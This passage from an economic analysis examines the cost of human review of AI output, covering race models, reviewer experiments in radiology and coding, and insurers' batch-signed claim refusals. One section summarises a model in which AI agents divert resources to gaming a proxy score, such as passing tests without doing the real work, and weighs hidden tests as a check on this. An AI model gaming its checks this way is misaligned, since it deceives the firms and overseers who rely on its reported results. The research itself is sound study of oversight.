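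Careful AI firms face the same pressure as the owner of a good car, but they can also respond by quietly dropping review. Once every careful firm has dropped review or closed, the lender pays 60 cents less per decision but loses $4.80 more through errors. Some trade also disappears. If firms sell at cost, an unreviewed assessment costs the lender $12.10 including errors, and a reviewed one costs $7.90. A lender that values an assessment at $10 therefore stops buying, although it would have gained $2.10 from a reviewed one.

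The buyer may itself be an AI system. In an example from *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), an AI agent preparing a contract review hires another agent from a public registry to summarise the indemnity clauses. The summary is fluent but wrong about who indemnifies whom, and the first agent copies it into the final document. The registry does not show that the hired agent runs on a smaller, cheaper model.

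If lenders could see which firm reviews, the careful firm would win as long as each error cost the lender at least $50, the gap between the firm's own loss and the break-even cost. Selective review would also become viable at the 0.2% error rate, because it adds 13 cents to the firm's cost and saves the lender 34 cents.

Even when buyers can see how carefully a product was checked, they have no reason to value the checking if the product's errors don't hurt them. An employer that buys software to screen job applicants may never learn about the good candidates it rejected, and would notice only that careful review raises the price. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of software that predicts whether defendants are safe to release before trial. Its biases are more likely to harm the accused than the authorities that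 buy it.

When buyers can't easily see whether a firm reviews decisions, the prospect of losing repeat business can keep it reviewing if they eventually find out about errors. A firm that secretly stops reviewing saves 60 cents per decision until the lender notices and leaves. Losing the lender deters the firm only if it makes a profit on each sale, because a firm selling at cost loses nothing when a customer goes. If the lender has a 10% chance each month of leaving for some other reason and would notice the missing review after one month, a profit of 7 cents per decision is enough to make continued review more profitable than secretly stopping. If noticing takes a year, the firm needs a profit of $1.52 per decision. Price competition reduces this profit, so it can weaken the firm's incentive to protect its reputation as well as review itself.

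A lender can easily take a long time to notice that a firm is careless. If it learns whether 100 assessments were correct, it will find at most one error 81% of the time with the careful firm and 40% of the time with the careless one. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that in expert work, buyers may be unable to judge correctness even after using the output, unless they pay for an expert evaluation. If buyers can't judge correctness, no profit margin is large enough to keep the firm honest.

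A trusted certificate could solve the problem, and in the example up to $4.20 per decision is available to pay for it. Its value depends on how many careless firms can also get one. Suppose every careful firm has the certificate and so do a third of the careless ones. A certified firm then has an 88% chance of being careful if 30% of all firms are careless, but only a 25% chance if 90% are.

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested a label of this kind on 330 people. Each person made 30 yes-or-no decisions about skin lesions, loan applications or hotel reviews, and could hand any decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%, but a third of the bad ones carried a high accuracy score. When three of the ten systems were bad, showing people the scores led to about 1.2 more correct answers in every ten. With six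 bad systems the gain was 0.8, and with nine it was too small to distinguish from chance.

People handed over about as many decisions with the scores as without them, but chose better systems. Another group had full information about quality and could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time, yet handed over only 58% of decisions. The experiment had fixed prices and no real sellers, so it shows how buyers use a label, not whether careful firms survive. Its bad systems were also much easier to detect than a firm with an error rate of 2% instead of 0.8%, because they were far worse.

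Certificates can also change behaviour in unwanted ways. Erlei and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices, but public report cards in health care led some providers to choose which patients to treat. An AI firm certified on its error rate might similarly turn away difficult cases.

### Racing to be first

Skipping checks can also save time. Several models examine this in races to build powerful AI, where the prize goes to whoever finishes first.

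*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is the "enmity" between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

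If teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a small cut x in safety raises a team's chance of winning by x ÷ μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth safety × e. The cut also adds a risk of disaster in the cases the team would have won anyway, which costs x ÷ n. The gain and the cost balance at

safety = μ ÷ (e × n)

with an upper limit of 1. More teams, fiercer enmity and a smaller role for skill all lower safety. The paper has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability or everyone's. With μ at 3 and e at 1, the probability of disaster is:

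| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Only their own | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 30% | 54% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities increases the danger in this model, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases it too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 10, the risk then falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut safety and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

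Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they spend a larger share of it on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but when there are few firms it can also make the result safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety.

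*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons AI labs go too fast. Each lab wants to beat its rivals to the prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the paper's main scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4%. The contest for the prize accounts for about 65% of that difference and the shared danger for the rest. This split is an average over the order in which the two causes are removed. If the starting probability of catastrophe is 25%, the contest's share falls to 44%. These numbers rest on assumed inputs, many of them from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

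The loan-assessment market has no prize for finishing first, so the careless firm wins only for Gan's other reason, which is that most of the damage from its errors falls on other people.

### When rivals hold back

Races can also end in mutual restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and if the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it, a disaster can end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, self-interest is enough to make the leader pause until safety knowledge catches up. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

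In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. When progress is visible, firms can respond to a rival that abandons restraint, which makes abandoning it less attractive. Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. Teams in their model choose their level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close just gives them a reason to hurry. Which model better fits human review would depend on whether a firm can detect a competitor's cut in review and respond before losing its customers.

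Askell and colleagues model a firm's choice about whether to be careful using four payoffs. Suppose a firm earns 10 if both firms are careful, 2 if only it is careful, 8 if only its rival is careful, and 4 if neither is. The firm does best to be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If legal liability takes 1 off each payoff for carelessness, anything above 25% is enough. But if being the only careless firm earned 12 instead of 8, the firm would do better to be careless however much it trusted its rival. Trust between firms can therefore prevent a race only where a firm earns more by matching a careful rival than by exploiting it.

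*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players in a laboratory race game were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so. They chose it less often when the risk to themselves was highest, though that difference was within the margin of error. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that can credibly commit to caution gets its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals only partly match one lab's restraint, so that restraint achieves much less than a common rule would.

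### From building AI to using it

Race models apply to the use of AI only where speed wins lasting business. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that even among developers, being first may not be an advantage, since a latecomer can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They suggest that drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers penalize them for failures.

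Companies that process invoices are not in a race that one of them will win, and their customers can switch next month. The closest parallel to a race is a new market in which firms rush to sign up customers who will find it costly to leave. In that market, a month spent building a review process could cost more than the reviewers' wages, and the break-even rule would have to include a large cost for delay.

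In most of the race models, each extra competitor makes the outcome worse, whereas in a price war two careless firms are enough to push the price down to $4.10, and a tenth firm changes little. In a race, a catastrophe also hurts the racers themselves, which gives them some reason for restraint, but when a firm wrongly refuses a loan, it bears only part of the damage and its competitors bear none.

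### How prices restrain AI agents

Market prices can also discourage AI agents from misusing the resources that firms give them. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that hand computing capacity to agents whose objective combines the firm's profit with a "proxy score". The score is credit for an apparent achievement, such as passing a software test without writing the software the firm wanted. An agent diverts capacity from useful work to the proxy until

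expected share of profit kept × extra profit from useful work = extra proxy score from diversion

When agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI to combine with their workers, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which pulls agents back towards it. With the values Pinter uses in several examples, a 20% fall in one firm's useful AI work raises the profit from each additional unit of that work by 16%. If the fall happens everywhere, wages fall too, and the increase is 20%. Most of the restraint on diversion comes from diminishing returns inside the firm, and lower wages add a little.

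A shared risk has the opposite effect. Pinter assumes that diversion raises the chance of a common loss, for example because agents at one firm damage systems that other firms depend on. The loss reduces profits but not proxy scores, so as it becomes more likely, useful work becomes less rewarding and agents divert more. In one extreme illustration, where a common loss destroys 99% of output, the same economy can settle with either 3% or 87% of its capacity diverted. Pinter also asked four language models for plausible values. Under their central answers, agents divert 1–7% of capacity and shared risk adds little, but these answers are guesses.

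Pinter then lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make the proxy less rewarding. Without a shared risk, they buy slightly too much, because each owner calculates the gain at the current wage. When all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and draws agents back towards the proxy. In Pinter's numerical example, owners overestimate the gain by about 6%.

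When a risk is shared, verification also protects other firms and households, but the owner who buys it ignores that benefit. The ignored benefit can be larger or smaller than the wage effect. Pinter's example has about a 4% chance of losing half of output, and its figures imply that the ignored benefit is roughly four times the wage effect. Owners in the example therefore buy too little verification, even though the risk is fairly modest.

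Moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification has a clearer result. Suppose all firms in the example cut capacity by 0.01 units, from about 1.2, and spend the savings on verification. The capacity that their agents divert to misuse falls by slightly more than 0.01, so useful work doesn't shrink. If there is a shared risk, the loss becomes less likely and people are better off. Without one, welfare barely changes, because the misuse was merely wasteful. The result holds for a small shift made by all firms together, starting from the amounts they would choose for themselves.

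Verification in this model changes what agents do, whereas a human reviewer usually catches errors afterwards. A review that leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged would not free any capacity, so the result applies best to spot checks and hidden tests that affect how agents work. The result also does not imply that governments should subsidise verification. A subsidy would generally change the mix of capacity and verification that firms choose, and Pinter notes that the effect on welfare would need a separate calculation.

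## Experiments on people who review AI output

The break-even rule depends on how long a review lasts and what share of errors it catches. The models take both numbers as given, but experiments can measure them. For years, most researchers instead asked whether a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. They did worst on tasks that involved making a decision and better on tasks that involved creating something.

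Some later evidence fits this pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But studies in which people and AI handle every case together provide little evidence about selective review. According to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, only three experiments in the meta-analysis divided the work between people and machines according to their strengths. More recent studies have tested that kind of division.

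### Sending fewer cases to people

The largest experiment is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI-supported group, the AI first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The AI also marked suspicious spots on the riskier images, but radiologists were told to read the image themselves before turning the marks on.

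In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results, including how many cancers were found after a clear screening.

| | Double reading | Reading with AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found | 262 | 338 |
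| Women recalled who had no cancer | 765 | 772 |
| Cancers that surfaced after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |

With AI, radiologists in the trial did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. The main outcome, the number of cancers that surfaced later, was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out the 20% increase that the trial's designers had set as the limit, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces these cancers.

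The trial counted readings, not minutes, so it didn't measure the saving in wages. Each reading would have had to take 79% longer with AI to cancel the saving, which seems unlikely. More importantly, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so MASAI is good evidence for dropping most second readings, but it didn't test dropping the first. The radiologists also often overruled the AI, recalling only 39% of the women in the riskiest 1%, although they had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Most of the sixteen radiologists were experienced, and they all used one AI product. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm).

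Giving people AI advice on every case has worked less well. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients, sometimes with an AI prediction and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not change their average accuracy and slowed them by about 4%, or seven seconds on a 2.8-minute case. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, improved their accuracy.

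The radiologists' answers moved towards the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. AI advice helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its full weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own judgment, although both came from the same X-ray, so they partly counted the same evidence twice.

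The researchers used these results to calculate the best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI. If a missed diagnosis is very harmful, the best division gives radiologists about half of the cases, mostly without showing them the AI's prediction. This would cause fewer errors than sending every case to radiologists, and would save $4.90 of the roughly $10 that each reading costs. The calculation covers one condition at a time, and no clinic has tried the division. Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

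In a later experiment for *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal and colleagues tested such divisions on real people. Online participants judged whether statements were true or false. The researchers used a first round to predict how accurate five policies would be, and in a second round each policy's accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. When the AI handled the cases it was confident about and people handled the rest, showing those people the AI's assessment added almost nothing to accuracy.

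That experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The researchers then estimated the effect of replacing it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026. With the newer model, the best policy sent far fewer statements to people and was barely more accurate than the AI alone. For this task and these untrained reviewers, better AI has removed nearly all the value of human review. The radiology results suggest that this is less likely where people have information the AI lacks, such as a patient's history.

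### How long checking takes

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened the work by 20%.

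Screen recordings showed that the programmers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, including about 11 minutes of review and clean-up. Writing prompts and waiting for answers also took time, so not all of the delay came from oversight. The trial didn't measure how many of the AI's errors the programmers caught. Its most useful lesson for firms may be that they can't find out how much time review takes by asking the reviewers.

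The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for programmers who had taken part in that trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both margins of error include a small slowdown. The true gain could be much larger, because the experiment tended to miss the programmers and tasks that AI helps most. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, explains that some programmers now rely on AI so heavily that they refuse to work without it, which leaves METR with a poor comparison group.

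Measuring time has also become harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many programmers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, so the time between a task's start and end no longer shows how long anyone worked on it. Running several agents should reduce the time spent waiting, because a programmer can check one agent's work while another is busy. It also means that programmers review work they didn't watch the agents do.

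### Checking an agent's finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies from Microsoft Research, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and runs code. It displays its plan, every action, and screenshots of the pages it visits.

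In the first study, participants ran three AI agent tasks at once, such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 31 attempts that reached a result, 16 got it wrong, including 10 of the 12 on the aquarium task. The most common error on that task, which affected six participants, was that the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three of the six noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

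The second study tested shorter summaries of finished work. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong, in about seven minutes each. With a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognized 65% but took nine minutes. Each format was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

The third study made a fairer comparison. Participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the ordinary display for four and an improved one for the other four. The improved display added the checklist and linked each item to the evidence for it.

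| | Ordinary display | Improved display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Judgements that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The last three rows matter most for the oversight tax. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report no meaningful effect on accuracy, and counts calculated from their published percentages and averages show why. With the improved display, reviewers worked slightly faster and raised two fewer false alarms, but they caught just as many errors as before and felt surer about the ones they missed. A manager who surveyed these reviewers would probably conclude that the new display had improved oversight.

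Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach looked reasonable. They also checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed mistakes elsewhere. With only twelve people, the study can't rule out a modest improvement in the catch rate. The catch rate of 54% may be higher than in ordinary use, because many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, and several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday work.

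### Why people miss rare errors

Half of the answers in that study were wrong. In most workplaces errors are much rarer, and rarity alone makes people more likely to miss them. The clearest evidence comes from radiology without AI. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

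Weak incentives to be attentive can't easily explain this gap, since the readers were professionals with a great deal at stake in both settings. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that when targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before they report one, but don't get worse at telling targets from other objects. This is sensible, because most suspicious objects are then harmless, but it produces more misses along with fewer false alarms.

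The catch rate and the false alarm rate are therefore linked. In the standard model of detection, a reviewer judges how suspicious each output is and stops those above some threshold. Suppose the suspicion levels of good and bad outputs follow bell curves of equal width, and the invented firm's reviewer catches 60% of errors with a false alarm rate of 2%. If the firm tells the reviewer to be stricter and the catch rate rises to 80%, the false alarm rate rises to about 7%. In a thousand decisions with 20 errors, the reviewer now stops 16 errors instead of 12, and about 70 good outputs instead of 20. An instruction to be careful can't raise the catch rate without adding false alarms, but better information or more time could.

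In the MASAI trial, radiologists could see the AI's risk score before they read an image. The designers hoped that this would make them more alert to cancer in high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms in low-risk ones. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from showing them the score.

An AI system's answer can also mislead a reviewer directly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 45%. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so some of the drop may have occurred because those images were harder to classify.

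Reviewers' habits also change over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have started checking less carefully. The study can't show which, because it had no random assignment, though patient mortality didn't change. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

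Reviewers may also lose skill. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before they began to use AI routinely, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the clinics could be responsible. The result is consistent with the models in which people lose the ability to check work they no longer do.

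### Training, first judgements and seeded errors

General training about AI doesn't seem to be enough. Sánchez reports a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so training may have reduced the problem without removing it. The radiologists in the X-ray experiments had studied the AI's performance, seen fifty examples of its output and passed a comprehension test, but still counted the same evidence twice.

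Practice at finding errors looks more promising. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. But after a short burst of practice in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right, their detection rate stayed high when targets became rare again. The participants were searching images in a laboratory, not reviewing an AI system's reasoning, but a firm could copy the method cheaply using past AI mistakes.

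In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues gave 19 veterinary radiologists an AI tool and had some of them commit to a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. This group agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Reviewers who use this method should therefore catch more AI errors but also reject more good output. Surprisingly, answering first didn't take longer. That result applies to work where the reviewer must examine the whole case anyway. A programmer who had to write the code before seeing the AI's version could end up doing as much work as without AI.

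Seeded errors have less direct evidence behind them than their popularity suggests. Yin and colleagues' tests of seeded errors as an incentive assumed how reviewers would respond. The two studies of rare targets give a separate reason to expect seeding to help, because it makes errors more common in the queue. If the real error rate is 0.2%, seeding errors into 5% of the queue means a reviewer sees an error about once in 20 outputs instead of once in 500. But if the seeded errors look different from real ones, reviewers may become alert only to the seeded kind.

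### Choosing a catch rate

The invented firm pays for three minutes of review and catches 60% of errors. Reviewers in the Microsoft study spent nearly four minutes and caught 54%. No experiment gives a catch rate that a firm can simply adopt as its own, but the measured rates show how much the break-even result can change. The table uses the firm's 2% error rate and $3.00 review cost per decision throughout.

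| Catch rate | Where it comes from | Firm's saving per decision | Society's saving per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | The invented example | $2.40 | $12.00 |
| 54% | People checking an agent's answers | $2.17 | $10.83 |
| 45% | Experienced radiologists given a wrong suggestion | $1.80 | $9.00 |
| 20% | Inexperienced radiologists given a wrong suggestion | $0.80 | $4.00 |

Society still gains from full review in every row, and would at any catch rate above 15%. The firm would need a catch rate of 75% to break even, which is higher than any in the table and slightly higher than the rate at which two Swedish radiologists caught cancers. Realistic catch rates therefore weaken the firm's reason to pay for review much more than society's.

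These findings also support selective review. If 2% of all outputs are wrong and the riskiest tenth contains 70% of the errors, then 14% of the outputs in a queue limited to that tenth are wrong. Reviewers should catch a larger share of errors when errors are that frequent, which would offset at least some of the extra difficulty of risky cases.

The time a firm pays reviewers for doesn't show how many errors they catch, so the firm has to measure the catch rate separately. Small samples are almost useless for this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 100 outputs that contain two defects, where a single miss changes the measured rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defects in the test set, a miss changes it by only 2.5 points. But reviewers do better when errors are common, so a test with many errors overstates the share they catch in ordinary work.

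A firm can avoid this by copying the hospital study and adding known errors to the normal queue at a low rate. With one known error per 200 outputs, reviewers would have to make 10,000 decisions to produce 50 results. If the true catch rate were 60%, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish meaningful review from approval without checking, but not to distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 54%.

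## Reviewer time in medicine, insurance, transport, banking and law

In a working service, the employer decides how much time reviewers get. Estimating the oversight tax requires four figures: the time per decision, the number of decisions each reviewer handles, the reviewer's pay, and review's share of the service's total cost. Few services publish all four, so most estimates combine reported figures with assumed ones. Many reported figures come from companies with an interest in them, or from those companies' critics.

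### Scans and clinical notes

In the chest X-ray experiments by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, radiologists spent 2.8 minutes on a case at a cost of about $10, which works out to 21 cases and $214 per hour of reading. Assuming the AI adds $1 per case, a radiologist who checks every case accounts for 91% of the cost of AI-assisted reading. If radiologists reviewed only the cases assigned to them under the division the researchers calculated, their cost would fall to $5.10 per case, which is still 84% of the total.

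Checking an AI's reading of a medical image takes a lot of time because the reviewer has to examine the whole image, which is the job the AI was meant to do. Even in the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every mammogram.

An AI system can listen to an appointment and draft the clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. The doctor was in the room, so checking takes little more than reading. Measured checking times are missing, but if a doctor who costs $200 an hour needed six minutes to write a note and two to check a draft, the check would cost $6.67 and the draft would still save $13.33 of the doctor's time. The doctor may notice a false statement in the draft, but has to remember a symptom to notice that the draft left it out. That is probably harder for doctors who leave all their notes until the evening.

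### Insurance claims

American health insurers refuse some claims because they consider the care medically unnecessary, and many states require a doctor to make that decision. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, whose plans cover 18 million people, were signing such refusals in batches. A program called PxDx first compared each procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. According to company documents, the doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. PxDx was more than a decade old and used a matching list, not modern AI, but the doctors had the same job as anyone who signs off a machine's decisions.

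At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a monthly dashboard from early 2022 that listed longer times for Cigna's other reviews: four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance, two to five minutes for most drug requests, and four and a half minutes for decisions on hospital discharge. At four minutes each, the 300,000 refusals would have kept about 60 doctors busy full time for the two months. Cigna shared the dashboard with a little over 70 doctors. Also assuming that a doctor costs $150 an hour, four minutes cost $10 and 1.2 seconds cost 5 cents.

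Four minutes may not be enough for meaningful review either. Nurses had already prepared these cases. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, said colleagues kept up by pasting in the nurse's wording. When she read the files, she found a newborn's request under the mother's name, and a refusal of a neck scan for a patient with an injured hip. Her managers told her to raise her productivity score to 70%. As the reporters reconstructed the score, 70% meant about 84 four-minute requests in an eight-hour day. Day also said nobody would tell her how often appeals reversed the doctors' decisions.

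Cigna disputes much of this. It said it doesn't allow doctors to rubber-stamp refusals, and that the four minutes was an average, whereas Day understood it as a maximum. It also said the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate but didn't explain how. However, the reporters' formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors listed.

PxDx also shows that expensive review can protect customers. Former executives told ProPublica that a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, counting data entry, a nurse's screening and a doctor's review. Paying small claims was cheaper. Cigna had been paying every claim for one nerve test without looking at the files. In 2014 it estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, so a refusal that cost $300 to process would have lost money. Nominal review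 cost almost nothing, so Cigna began refusing many of these claims, still without reading the files.

The break-even rule also works differently for refusals, because a wrongful refusal usually makes the insurer money. One patient in ProPublica's report, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test that Cigna refused to cover. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. Even if every appeal succeeded, the insurer would pay out an average of $17.50 for each $350 claim it wrongly refused and keep the other $332.50. A reviewer who caught the mistake would cost the insurer that $332.50 as well as the reviewer's wages, so catching more mistakes could not make review profitable. Where an employer funds the plan, the saving goes to the employer. The patient appealed, lost the first round, and won seven months after the test, when an outside reviewer found the test necessary.

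Three years of litigation haven't settled whether the 1.2-second figure is accurate. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls it inaccurate and says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. By then the court had dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits but let two others proceed, one for breach of Cigna's duty to plan members and one under California's unfair competition law. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and arguments over whether the case can cover all affected patients would run into March 2027.

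In a similar case, patients allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to refuse care after hospital stays, in breach of their insurance agreements. The company says the program is a guide for planning recovery. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over performance reviews and pay records for its medical directors, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Those records could supply the missing pay figure and show whether managers rewarded reviewers for speed.

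Newer public data show how often insurers refuse requests, but not how much work goes into those decisions. *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reports that insurers refused between 2% and 25% of requests for advance approval in 2025. A high rate could result from careless review or from weaker requests. UnitedHealth's own audit found minor problems in how the company writes its medical policies but didn't examine how staff apply them (Parduhn, 2026, *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*).

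Review also burdens patients and doctors in ways that dashboards don't record. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, is testing AI-assisted advance approval for several services. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports complaints of red tape. For a patient waiting for treatment, the delay can easily matter more than the four minutes the reviewer spends.

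### Driverless cars

Remote staff help driverless taxis when the driving software meets something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles that gave over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week (Waymo, 2026).

With 70 agents on duty at all times, there are 43 cars per agent, but many of those cars are parked or charging at any moment. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles every hour. If a working car averages 15 miles an hour, roughly 1,600 are moving at once, or 23 per agent. The agents work a total of 11,760 hours a week, an average of 106 seconds per ride.

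Figures for agents' pay are missing. If agents earn an average of $20 an hour, with half of them in the Philippines, remote assistance costs 59 cents a ride, or 3% of an assumed $20 fare. Supervisors, cleaners, mechanics and the staff who recover stranded cars would add to the cost of running the service, but most of their work isn't review.

In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the industry, Waymo explained that these agents answer requests from the driving software and then return to a pool. They don't watch the cars. An answer takes seconds on average, and the software resolves most requests before an agent replies. This is selective review in which the AI picks the cases, so agents can't catch a mistake that the software makes confidently. Agents presumably spend much of the 106 seconds waiting for requests.

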